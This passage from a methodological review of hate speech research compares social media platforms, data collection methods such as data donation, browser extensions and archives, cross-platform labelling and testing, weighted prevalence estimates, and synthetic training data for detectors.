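Hateful posts did worse on Reddit and better on Instagram, while the results for Facebook were mixed. The Reddit result is based on mean scores. The median hateful post there scored 6, compared with 3 for other posts, so a few very popular harmless posts probably raised the mean for the others. Clausen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maarouf and colleagues that found hateful tweets spread further through retweets, but Davey's team found no such advantage. Both studies are about Twitter, so the platform can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that Davey's comparison group included only tweets containing a word associated with hate.

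Posts about the same event also appear on several platforms. Gerard and colleagues grouped posts from three platforms into 2,513 narratives, each about one event or claim, and found 99.2% of the narratives on at least two of the platforms. After an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, TikTok users speculated about a conspiracy, X users discussed the charges, and Truth Social users discussed the suspect's role.

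The team then recorded when each kind of hostile rhetoric first appeared in a narrative. Language that separates "us" from "them" tended to come early, dehumanisation later and scapegoating last. If a kind of rhetoric had started on TikTok, a researcher with data from X alone would date it too late and might get the order wrong. Matassi and Boczkowski (2021) also point out that people use platforms in relation to one another, often several at a time. So a user's activity on one site may respond to something on another that the researcher never sees.

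### Whether moderation works

Davey's team also found that, about a month later, 11.5% of flagged posts from September 2022 had disappeared from Facebook, 14.8% from Instagram, 18.2% from Twitter and 26.0% from Reddit. A post can disappear because its author deleted it or, on Reddit, because a volunteer moderator removed it, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. The researchers did not report how many harmless posts disappeared over the same period, which would have given a baseline for ordinary deletion.

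The samples and the classifier add more uncertainty. Instagram's figure is based on 17 of 115 posts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 21%, which includes the figures for both Facebook and Twitter. More than a third of the Facebook posts that the classifier flagged were probably not hateful. If only hateful posts had disappeared, about 18% of the hateful posts on Facebook and 26% of those on Twitter would have disappeared.

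The companies also enforce different rules. Rizwan and colleagues compared the policies of 14 platforms and found that Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok and Gab had no strict definition of hate speech. WhatsApp, TikTok and three others gave users no specific label for reporting hateful content. If a study found that user reports led to quick removals on X, the result might not apply to a platform where users can't label a post as hateful when they report it.

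Even a sound study of one platform can overstate the benefit of moderation, because banned users may move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook bans a group and loses 1,000 hateful posts a week, while the same people write 400 more on Telegram. The total falls by 600, but a study of Facebook alone would show a drop of 1,000. Lupu and colleagues note that extremists are known to move to less moderated sites after a ban, but it is still unclear how many do so and whether they become more extreme there.

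Results from moderated platforms don't all agree either. Lupu's team found that hate speech increased on the platforms they studied, including moderated ones, but they cite earlier studies in which extremist content declined on YouTube. The studies differ in content type and format as well as platform, since the YouTube studies examined extremist videos and Lupu's examined hateful text.

### Images, video and closed conversations

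Nearly all of these comparisons are about written language. Of the 145 studies that Clausen and colleagues reviewed, 96% also analysed written language, while only 11 looked at images and three at audiovisual content. Only two of the 53 studies that used YouTube analysed audio or video. The review's search terms included TikTok, Snapchat, Twitch, Discord, WhatsApp and Signal, but each platform appeared in fewer than 5% of the studies.

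Research on a video platform can be limited to text. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) measures the toxicity of comments under videos that TikTok showed to adult and youth accounts. The median score was about 0.03 for both, and the 95th percentile was below 0.3, well under the usual threshold of 0.5 to 0.7 for calling a comment toxic. These scores are reassuring about the comments, but a hateful video with polite comments would also get a low score.

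*ImpliHateVid* (Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what a text-only study would miss. The team collected 2,009 short videos, half of them hateful. A BERT model that received only the transcripts was right 69% of the time, compared with 88% for the team's own model, which also used images and sound.

Video datasets come from as narrow a range of sources as the older text datasets. Rehman and colleagues took their videos from BitChute and Odysee, two alternatives to YouTube. They chose BitChute because it has little moderation and hosts a lot of hateful material that mainstream sites have banned. HateMM, an earlier dataset of 1,083 videos, also relies on BitChute. MultiHateClip is an exception, with 2,000 videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili. Collecting videos where hate is common saves labelling time, as it does with text, but it favours the kinds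 of hate that YouTube removes over the kinds that stay up. Rehman's team also based their guidelines for labelling the BitChute and Odysee videos on YouTube's hate speech policy.

The researchers' choice of videos may also have made the task easier. The harmless videos in ImpliHateVid have 175 words on average and the hateful ones have 80 to 85, although they run for similar lengths of time. A model could score well partly by learning that people talk more in harmless videos, which is unlikely to help it on TikTok.

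These datasets consist of uploaded videos. Live streams and voice chat in games or on Discord are harder to study because there may be nothing to collect unless someone records them at the time. Only the participants have the text of private messages.

Researchers can still study conversations they cannot read by asking people about them. *Platform Matters*, by Mitchelstein, Boczkowski and Giuliano, used 158 interviews and a survey of 700 people in Argentina to study political talk on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and WhatsApp, and found that it worked differently on each. Researchers could use the same method to study hate in closed WhatsApp groups. But people may forget what they saw or hide what they wrote, so the method is probably better at measuring how much hate people receive than how much they write.

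### The case for concentrating on one platform

These problems with comparisons are a good reason to study one platform well. The Ofcom report covers five platforms but can't be used to tell which has the most hate. The random samples from Twitter give a usable estimate for that platform, and adding four badly sampled platforms would not have improved that estimate.

A shared source also lets researchers check one another's work. Several teams examined the Waseem and Hovy tweets and found how much a few users, the search terms and testing mistakes had inflated the published results. If each team had studied a different platform, it would have been much harder to tell whether a different result came from the method or from the posts.

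Some questions are about X itself, so researchers need data from X to answer them. In 2025 Hickey and colleagues, whose work Clausen and colleagues review, found that hateful tweets received significantly more likes after Elon Musk bought the company than before. X may also matter out of proportion to its number of users, because politicians and journalists use it. If a hateful post there leads to a news story or a speech in parliament, it reaches people who don't use X.

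That last argument justifies giving X more attention than its audience alone would, but it does not establish how much more, and it applies to other platforms too. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Under the Twitter streetlight*, much of the language of the American alt-right originated on 4chan in the early 2010s, yet the organisation found only six articles about 4chan in the databases it searched. A researcher it interviewed suggested that the media are more likely to cite new work on Twitter or Facebook. If so, some of X's apparent importance comes from the attention that journalists and academics already give it.

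### Twitter as a model organism

The most developed objection to relying on one platform comes from Tufekci (2014). *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data* compares Twitter to a model organism, a species such as the fruit fly that biologists study intensively to understand life in general. Of the 72 full papers at a leading social media conference in 2013, almost half relied mainly or only on Twitter.

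Tufekci accepts that this way of working can be very productive, because many researchers can share data, tools and problems. But biologists chose the fruit fly partly because it breeds easily in a laboratory and is fairly insensitive to its surroundings, and that insensitivity makes it a poor choice for studying how surroundings affect development. Barbara McClintock was working on maize, which was not a model organism at the time, when she discovered that genes can change position. Other scientists disbelieved the result at first, partly because it did not come from a model organism, and the effect was harder to see in the species they preferred.

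By this argument, even a Twitter sample that perfectly matched the adult population would only show how people behave on Twitter. Twitter posts are short and public, and users can follow anyone without permission, while a Facebook friendship requires both people to agree. Tufekci's example is a study in which links shared on Twitter carried information from the Arab uprisings to the outside world. That finding can't be extended to social media in general, because Twitter's design makes it unusually good at connecting separate communities.

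Studying a single platform may reveal a process that is hard to see elsewhere, as studying maize did for McClintock. Clausen and colleagues mention a 2020 study of anti-Islam Facebook groups in which members' shared humour made hateful views seem acceptable. That process depends on members who know the group's tone and keep returning, so it would be hard to find in a collection of single tweets gathered by keyword. None of the 145 studies that Clausen and colleagues reviewed examined how platforms help people form such communities. Only two measured how visible hateful posts were, and both used Twitter data.

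Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas (2021) reviewed 104 articles for *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media*. They found little diversity of platforms or countries, and little use of critical race perspectives, which treat racism as a feature of institutions as well as of individuals. They want researchers to examine how users' habits and platforms' policies together shape racism. Collecting posts from more platforms would not achieve this if researchers still only counted hateful posts.

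Tufekci's argument is strongest for claims about how hate works. Across platforms, reactions to the same killing ranged from a tenfold rise in hate to almost nothing, and hateful posts attracted more likes than others on Instagram but fewer on Reddit. A study of one platform therefore cannot establish a general rule about either. Studying X alone is enough to estimate how much hate is on X or to measure the effect of a policy change there. Claims about targets generalize only in part, because racism is prominent on very different platforms but the wording and the less common targets may not carry over.

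The comparability argument is also sound, but it supports using shared datasets, not Twitter datasets in particular. Researchers could check one another's work just as well on a shared collection from several platforms, such as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments, and could also see whether a result holds on all three.

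## Designing a study that depends less on one platform

Teams that start with the data they can get often end up with a question that fits only one platform. Starting with the question instead takes seven steps, which apply to a study of online hate as well as to a new detector:

1. State the target population.
2. List the platforms that make it up and give each a weight.
3. Decide which platforms to sample, and how.
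4. Label all the posts under one set of instructions.
5. Keep whole platforms out of training and test on them.
6. Report results for each platform before combining them.
7. State what the study did not cover.

### The population and its platforms

A description of the target population needs to name the people, the place, the period and the unit, such as posts or views. "Posts, comments and videos that adults in Germany saw on social media in October 2026" is specific enough, but "hate speech in English" omits most of these details. In HateDay's random samples from India and Kenya, where users tweet mainly in English, Tonneau and colleagues found that religious hate made up 41% of all hate in India and none of it in Kenya. A detector that misses religious hate would therefore do badly in India, but this flaw would not affect its results on the Kenyan sample.

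If the unit is views, each platform's weight is its share of all those views. Usage surveys count people rather than views, but viewing histories that users donate to researchers can supply some of the missing data. Platforms keep these histories for different lengths of time. Wedel and Ohme report in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* that TikTok typically supplies three months and Instagram only seven days, so a comparison of the two has to use the same seven days. A team with only survey figures should base its weights on daily use, which is closer to views than occasional use. Any of these weights will be rough, but running the final calculation with two or three plausible sets can show whether the conclusion changes.

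### Ways to collect beyond an open API

An open API may be enough for Bluesky posts or YouTube comments. For other platforms, researchers have six main alternatives.

| Method | What it reaches | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application under the Digital Services Act | Public posts on very large platforms, for research on risks in the EU | Months of waiting, sometimes a legal dispute | Smaller platforms; posts removed before collection |
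| Data donated by users | Private groups and viewing histories | Payments, recruiters, anonymisation | People who cannot or will not donate |
| Browser extension | What people see and click in a browser | Payments, software maintenance | Phone apps; people who refuse tracking |
| Research account | What a platform shows to a chosen profile | Staff time to run accounts and label what they see | What users with real histories and friends see |
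| Partnership or company tool | Whatever the company agrees to share | Negotiation, dependence on the company | Whatever the company withholds |
| Public archive | Past posts, including some that are now gone | Storage and checking | Platforms that nobody archived |

According to Gardener, Ofcom concluded that no single mechanism can meet all researchers' needs. A study of several platforms will therefore probably combine methods. If researchers use donated data for WhatsApp and an archive for Reddit, a difference between the two could come from the methods rather than the platforms. To help check for this, they could also collect a sample, even a small one, from every platform using the same method.

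### Who donates data

Donation is the only method in the table that regularly reaches private conversations. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a tool for collecting messages from WhatsApp groups in India and Brazil. A recruiter visits a donor, who scans a code with a phone and deselects any groups they want to withhold. The tool copies up to two months of past messages and two months of future ones, and removes names and phone numbers before storing them. It leaves out one-to-one chats and groups with fewer than four members. The other members of a donated group never consent, and the median group in the Indian pilot had 104 members, so the ethical case depends heavily on anonymisation.

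When Garimella and Chauchard's team approached randomly selected people in one Indian district, fewer than 15% donated WhatsApp data. More than half of those contacted had no smartphone, had no data connection or barely used WhatsApp. The team then hired many local recruiters, each of whom found a few donors nearby to fill quotas. They collected 1,094 groups from 379 people this way at a fraction of the cost, but the sample was no longer random.

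*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) used WhatsApp data donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, covering 5,953 groups. A professional fact-checker labelled about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" and found that 111 were hateful. Harmful items, which also included misinformation and propaganda, spread further than other items. The study cannot show how common hate is on WhatsApp, because privacy rules kept the team from labelling ordinary messages, and only about 1% of messages in the earlier pilots were marked as "forwarded many times".

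Matching donors to the census does not make their messages representative either. In the Indian pilot, Hindu donors had many more large, active groups than Muslim donors, and upper-caste donors had more than lower-caste ones. Pooling all the messages could therefore produce a dataset with many messages about Muslims but few written by them. Giving each donor equal weight would reduce this imbalance.

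Donation rates are also low in Europe. Wedel and Ohme asked 2,318 members of a German online panel for data from the platforms they used, offering €5 for the first donation and €3 for each additional one. Only 12.8% donated anything, and rates for individual platforms ranged from 5.8% of TikTok users to 8.2% of Instagram users. At YouTube's rate of 7.7%, a team would have to ask about 13,000 users to get 1,000 donors. Donors could delete individual items before submitting, which made some files much less complete. During the second wave, Facebook changed the structure of its download files, and the researchers lost an unknown number of donations because their program could no longer read them.

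Asking for more data can reduce the number of donors further. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requests for longer Facebook and Instagram histories increased dropout, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files. Even with a complete viewing history, researchers often have to look up the videos it lists, and some may be gone by then.

Many people who are willing to donate their data fail at the technical steps. Keusch et al. (2024), in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data*, found that around 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate but only about a third of them succeeded. Trust in researchers was associated with both willingness and success. *The blind spot in data donations*, a Dutch study, found that age and digital skills were related to donating, while trust and privacy concerns were not. The studies differ on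 trust, but both suggest that practical help would allow more people to donate.

The most reassuring evidence on data donation comes from a talk by Ernesto de León, summarised in *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026). His project invited about 4,600 people from a Dutch probability sample to donate their data, and 500 did. The donors were older, more educated and less left-leaning than the rest, and had better digital skills. Yet the relationships between people's traits and their online behaviour were often similar in the two groups, although some changed direction.

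That helps a study of who sees more hate, which is about relationships between variables, much more than a study of how much hate people see, because that figure depends on the mix of donors. The project examined activities such as reading news and using search engines, so it leaves open whether people who write hate speech are as willing to donate their data as everyone else. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving a questionnaire to everyone invited, including those who then refuse to donate. Researchers can use the answers to correct for differences they measured, but not for unknown reasons for refusing.

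### Browser extensions and research accounts

A browser extension records what a volunteer sees as it happens, so the record survives if the platform later deletes the video. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recruited volunteers from a survey of 4,000 Americans. Of the 2,000 people in the nationally representative part, 778 (39%) installed the extension, but only 97 (10%) of another 1,000 people chosen for high racial or gender resentment did.

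The study found that resentful people watched most of the extremist videos, and these people, whom it most needed as volunteers, were the hardest to recruit. Some of the shortfall may be because only Chrome and Firefox users could take part. The researchers used survey weights to restore each group's share of the population, but the weights cannot correct the results if the 97 people who accepted tracking watch milder videos than the 903 who did not take part.

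Equipment requirements can also exclude people. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a study of election misinformation on YouTube, required volunteers to have Chrome and at least 8 gigabytes of memory and to run an extension for nine days. This excluded many people with older computers and everyone who watches only on a phone.

Studies that use research accounts don't need to recruit participants. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) set up accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. They rated 3,000 videos for many kinds of harm, including hate. On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the younger accounts during passive scrolling were harmful, compared with 8% for the older ones.

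Such figures depend on how the accounts behave and what the researchers count. Eltaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used ten accounts to explore what boys and young men see. Baker and colleagues classed 61.5% of the content on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok as problematic, a category that included racism and anti-feminism. Neither study gives the rate for YouTube as a whole. To estimate it, researchers would also have to know how many real users resemble each account. Such accounts are better suited to experiments in which only one thing changes, such as the stated age.

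Real users' subscriptions are particularly hard to imitate. Chen and colleagues found that only 3% of participants who did not already subscribe to an alternative or extremist channel watched a video from such a channel through a recommendation. A research account that only followed recommendations would miss people who arrive by subscription or from a link on another site.

### Applications, company tools and archives

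Researchers could get a random sample of public posts by applying under the Digital Services Act, without needing volunteers or test accounts. But only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback such a sample, so a team relying on this route should have a second method ready.

In a partnership, a company gives selected researchers data that others cannot get and can usually decide what they may study or publish. Meta's CrowdTangle tool was a looser arrangement with some of the same limits. *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (2025) used it to study Facebook hate groups that graduate students had identified by reading posts. The tool covered only public pages and groups, and Meta's terms prevented the team from sharing the posts. Now that CrowdTangle is closed, another team could not check the original labels or collect the posts in the same way.

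Archives make studies easier to repeat and can preserve posts that moderators later removed. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), which examines how people who post hate react to replies that oppose it, collected its Reddit conversations through Pushshift. But an archive exists only if someone collected the posts at the time. Archives therefore favour platforms that were once easy to collect from, such as Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and relying on them can reproduce the imbalance a study was designed to avoid.

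### Labelling and testing across platforms

A study should use the same instructions, definition of hate speech, pool of labellers and way of settling disagreements for every platform. Labellers should receive posts from all platforms mixed in random order. If they label all the posts from X in March and all the YouTube comments in June, any gradual change in their standards will look like a difference between the platforms. They also need comparable context, since a YouTube comment may make sense only with the video, and a reply on X only with the post above it.

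Existing datasets can save money, but their annotators followed different instructions. Before adding an old Twitter dataset to new Facebook data, a team can relabel a few hundred of the tweets using its own instructions. If many labels change, the team should relabel the rest or leave the dataset out.

The study needs a random sample from each platform for testing and estimating prevalence. For training, the team can add posts that are more likely to be hateful, as long as it keeps the training data separate from the random samples.

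The team tests the detector by leaving out one platform at a time. With four platforms, it trains four versions, each on three platforms, and tests each version on the one left out. It must also set each version's threshold for flagging posts without using data from the left-out platform. The released version can learn from all four. The four test scores give some idea of how the detector would perform on a fifth platform, but four is a small number, so the lowest score is as informative as the average.

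Copies of the same post can spoil this test, because people share memes and slogans across platforms. To trace messages between WhatsApp groups, Liu and colleagues used hashing, which turns each text, image or video into a short code so that near-identical items get similar codes. Researchers can use the same technique to find and remove training posts that also appear on the platform kept for testing.

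### Combining the platforms into one estimate

Overall prevalence is the sum of each platform's prevalence *p* multiplied by its weight *W*:

prevalence = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

In this hypothetical example, a team has labelled 10,000 items, but 80% of them come from the smallest platform because its data were the easiest to get.

| Platform | Share of views | Hateful share of views | Items in sample | Hateful items | Weight per item |
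|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1.5% | 8,000 | 120 | 0.125 |

The correct estimate is 0.60 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 0.3% + 0.10 × 1.5%, or 0.36%. Pooling the sample gives 125 hateful items out of 10,000, or 1.25%, about 3.5 times the correct figure. The last column corrects this by dividing each platform's share of views by its share of the sample. Each item from A then counts as six items and each item from C as one eighth of an item, so the hateful items add up to 12 + 9 + 15 = 36 in 10,000.

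The calculation assumes that the items from each platform are a representative sample of views. A random sample of posts is not, because a post with a million views is as likely to be selected as a post with ten. The team would have to weight each post by its view count or select posts in proportion to their views. If the items from C came from a keyword search, the 1.5% would be wrong, and the platform weights would not correct it.

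Weighting removes the bias but adds no data. More than half of the estimate comes from five hateful items on A and B, and its 95% margin of error is about ±0.20 percentage points. Dividing the same 10,000 items in proportion to views (6,000, 3,000 and 1,000) would have reduced the margin to about ±0.12 points.

When calculating a detector's overall recall, each platform's weight is again its share of hateful views. Platform C has 10% of all views but 42% of hateful views (0.15 / 0.36). Suppose the detector finds 80% of hateful views on A, 70% on B and 50% on C. Its overall recall is 65%, but weighting by all views would overstate it as 74%. If the team publishes results for each platform separately, readers can apply their own weights.

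### Platforms without a sample

Suppose the team could not collect anything from C. The weight per item for C would be 10% divided by zero, which is undefined. Rescaling the weights of A and B to two thirds and one third gives an estimate of 0.23%. Using that estimate for all three platforms assumes that hate on C is exactly as common as the weighted average on A and B.

The team knows that A and B contribute 0.21 percentage points to the total and that C contributes a tenth of its own unknown prevalence. If other evidence suggests that between 0% and 3% of views on C are hateful, the total lies between 0.21% and 0.51%, before accounting for sampling error. Without such evidence, the team should restrict its conclusion to A and B. The same applies to missing parts of a platform, such as closed Facebook groups or live streams.

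### Whether synthetic posts can fill the gap

Researchers can write posts themselves or generate them with language models instead of collecting real ones, which requires no platform's permission. Functional tests such as HateCheck use short sentences, each written to check one ability. Some are hateful sentences with deliberate misspellings, and others quote hate to condemn it. A low score points to a specific weakness on any platform where such sentences occur, but a high score does not mean that a detector works on real posts, as the HateDay comparison showed.

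*PersonaHate* uses generated posts for training. The researchers took long, hateful posts from 4chan's politics board and had GPT-4o describe the kind of person likely to have written each one. They selected 1,285 of these personas and added 1,000 from a general collection. Eight language models then wrote two or three sentences about each of 34 groups in the voice of each persona, once with positive views and once with negative ones. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automated judges labelled it hateful. Generating the texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor, not counting labelling. At 52 cents each, the price Rahman's team paid, human labels for the final training set of 67,452 texts would cost about $35,000.

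The table compares F1 scores, out of 100, for a small model trained on this set (DeBERTa), a detector trained on 13 existing datasets (Cardiff-RoBERTa), and a large prompted model.

| Test dataset | Source | DeBERTa, trained on PersonaHate | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | Language models | 88.9 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Davidson | Twitter | 78.8 | 90.8 | 83.9 |
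| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 70.9 | 68.8 | 72.3 |
| Average | | 77.5 | 78.5 | 81.1 |

On average, DeBERTa scores within a point of Cardiff-RoBERTa without training on any human-written posts. But its best result is on the one test set written by language models. On the other three, it averages 73.7, compared with 77.1 for Cardiff-RoBERTa and 78.4 for Llama. Cardiff-RoBERTa may have an advantage on those three, because its 13 training datasets could include some of the test data. The researchers also removed posts that labellers had called offensive but not hateful, so the scores do not show how often the detectors misclassify ordinary insults as hate.

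Generated posts seem to inherit features of the data behind them. Although the models never copied the 4chan posts, 21.3% of the texts GPT-4o-mini wrote in the voice of 4chan personas were hateful, compared with 6.8% for the general personas. The texts from 4chan personas also had a less varied vocabulary. Each generator also had a recognisable style. With 10,000 training examples, using eight generators instead of one raised average F1 by about 4 points.

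The instructions also shape the style. The models wrote monologues for characters in a novel. The median length was over 400 characters, while a tweet in the Davidson dataset could have at most 140. Human judges thought that humans had written 59% of a sample of the texts, and rated the texts 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for HateXplain posts. But a text can sound natural without resembling posts on a particular platform, so researchers need real Facebook comments, for example, to check whether generated posts resemble them.

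Synthetic data are more useful when a topic is too new to have a labelled collection. The same team generated 540 examples about topics such as vaccines and the Capitol riot. Training on them raised the F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 61.0 to 76.7 on a benchmark of hate about those topics. Researchers cannot use generated posts to estimate prevalence, because whoever generates the posts decides how many are hateful. *PersonaHate* likewise uses its texts for training and outside datasets for testing.

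### Judging someone else's dataset or detector

Most dataset users did not see these decisions being made and depend on the documentation to learn about them. A data statement is a short description of how the makers chose the texts, who wrote them and who labelled them. Many datasets lack this information. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) reviewed 48 detection systems from 2016 to 2020 and found that only a third came with any discussion of possible biases, limitations or data quality. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 did not describe the labellers and 69 gave no clear account of how the makers checked the labels.

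These gaps can hide mismatches between labellers and the posts they label. For example, Tonneau and colleagues report that 48% of the crowd workers who labelled Founta's English tweets were from Venezuela. In their survey of eight languages, they recommend tying each dataset to a place as well as a language, choosing labellers from that place, and describing those labellers. They also want dataset creators to publish an anonymised version and share the full data on request, under conditions that protect users. Wang and colleagues add that creators should record their own value judgements, because every definition of hate speech emphasises some kinds and leaves out others.

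The following checklist combines these recommendations with the steps above. A poor answer does not always rule a dataset out. For example, a dataset that contains only tweets may be fine for a tool that will run only on X.

| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Which people, place and period should the posts represent? | The title refers to "online hate", but the posts come from one platform |
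| How many posts come from each platform? | The documentation gives only a total |
| How did the makers select the posts? | They do not publish the search terms or say how they combined methods |
| How many people wrote the hateful posts? | A few accounts wrote most of them, or nobody counted |
| What counts as hate speech, and what did the makers decide to leave out? | There is no definition, or it omits a group that matters to the user |
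| Who labelled the posts, and do they know the place the posts come from? | The makers name only a crowdsourcing company |
| How did the makers settle disagreements? | They used one labeller or deleted the disputed posts |
| Did anyone test the detector on another platform and on a random sample? | The only score comes from held-back posts in the same collection |
| What are precision and recall for hateful posts on each platform? | The makers report one average for all classes and platforms |
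| Can other teams still obtain the same posts? | The dataset contains only identifiers, and many posts are gone |
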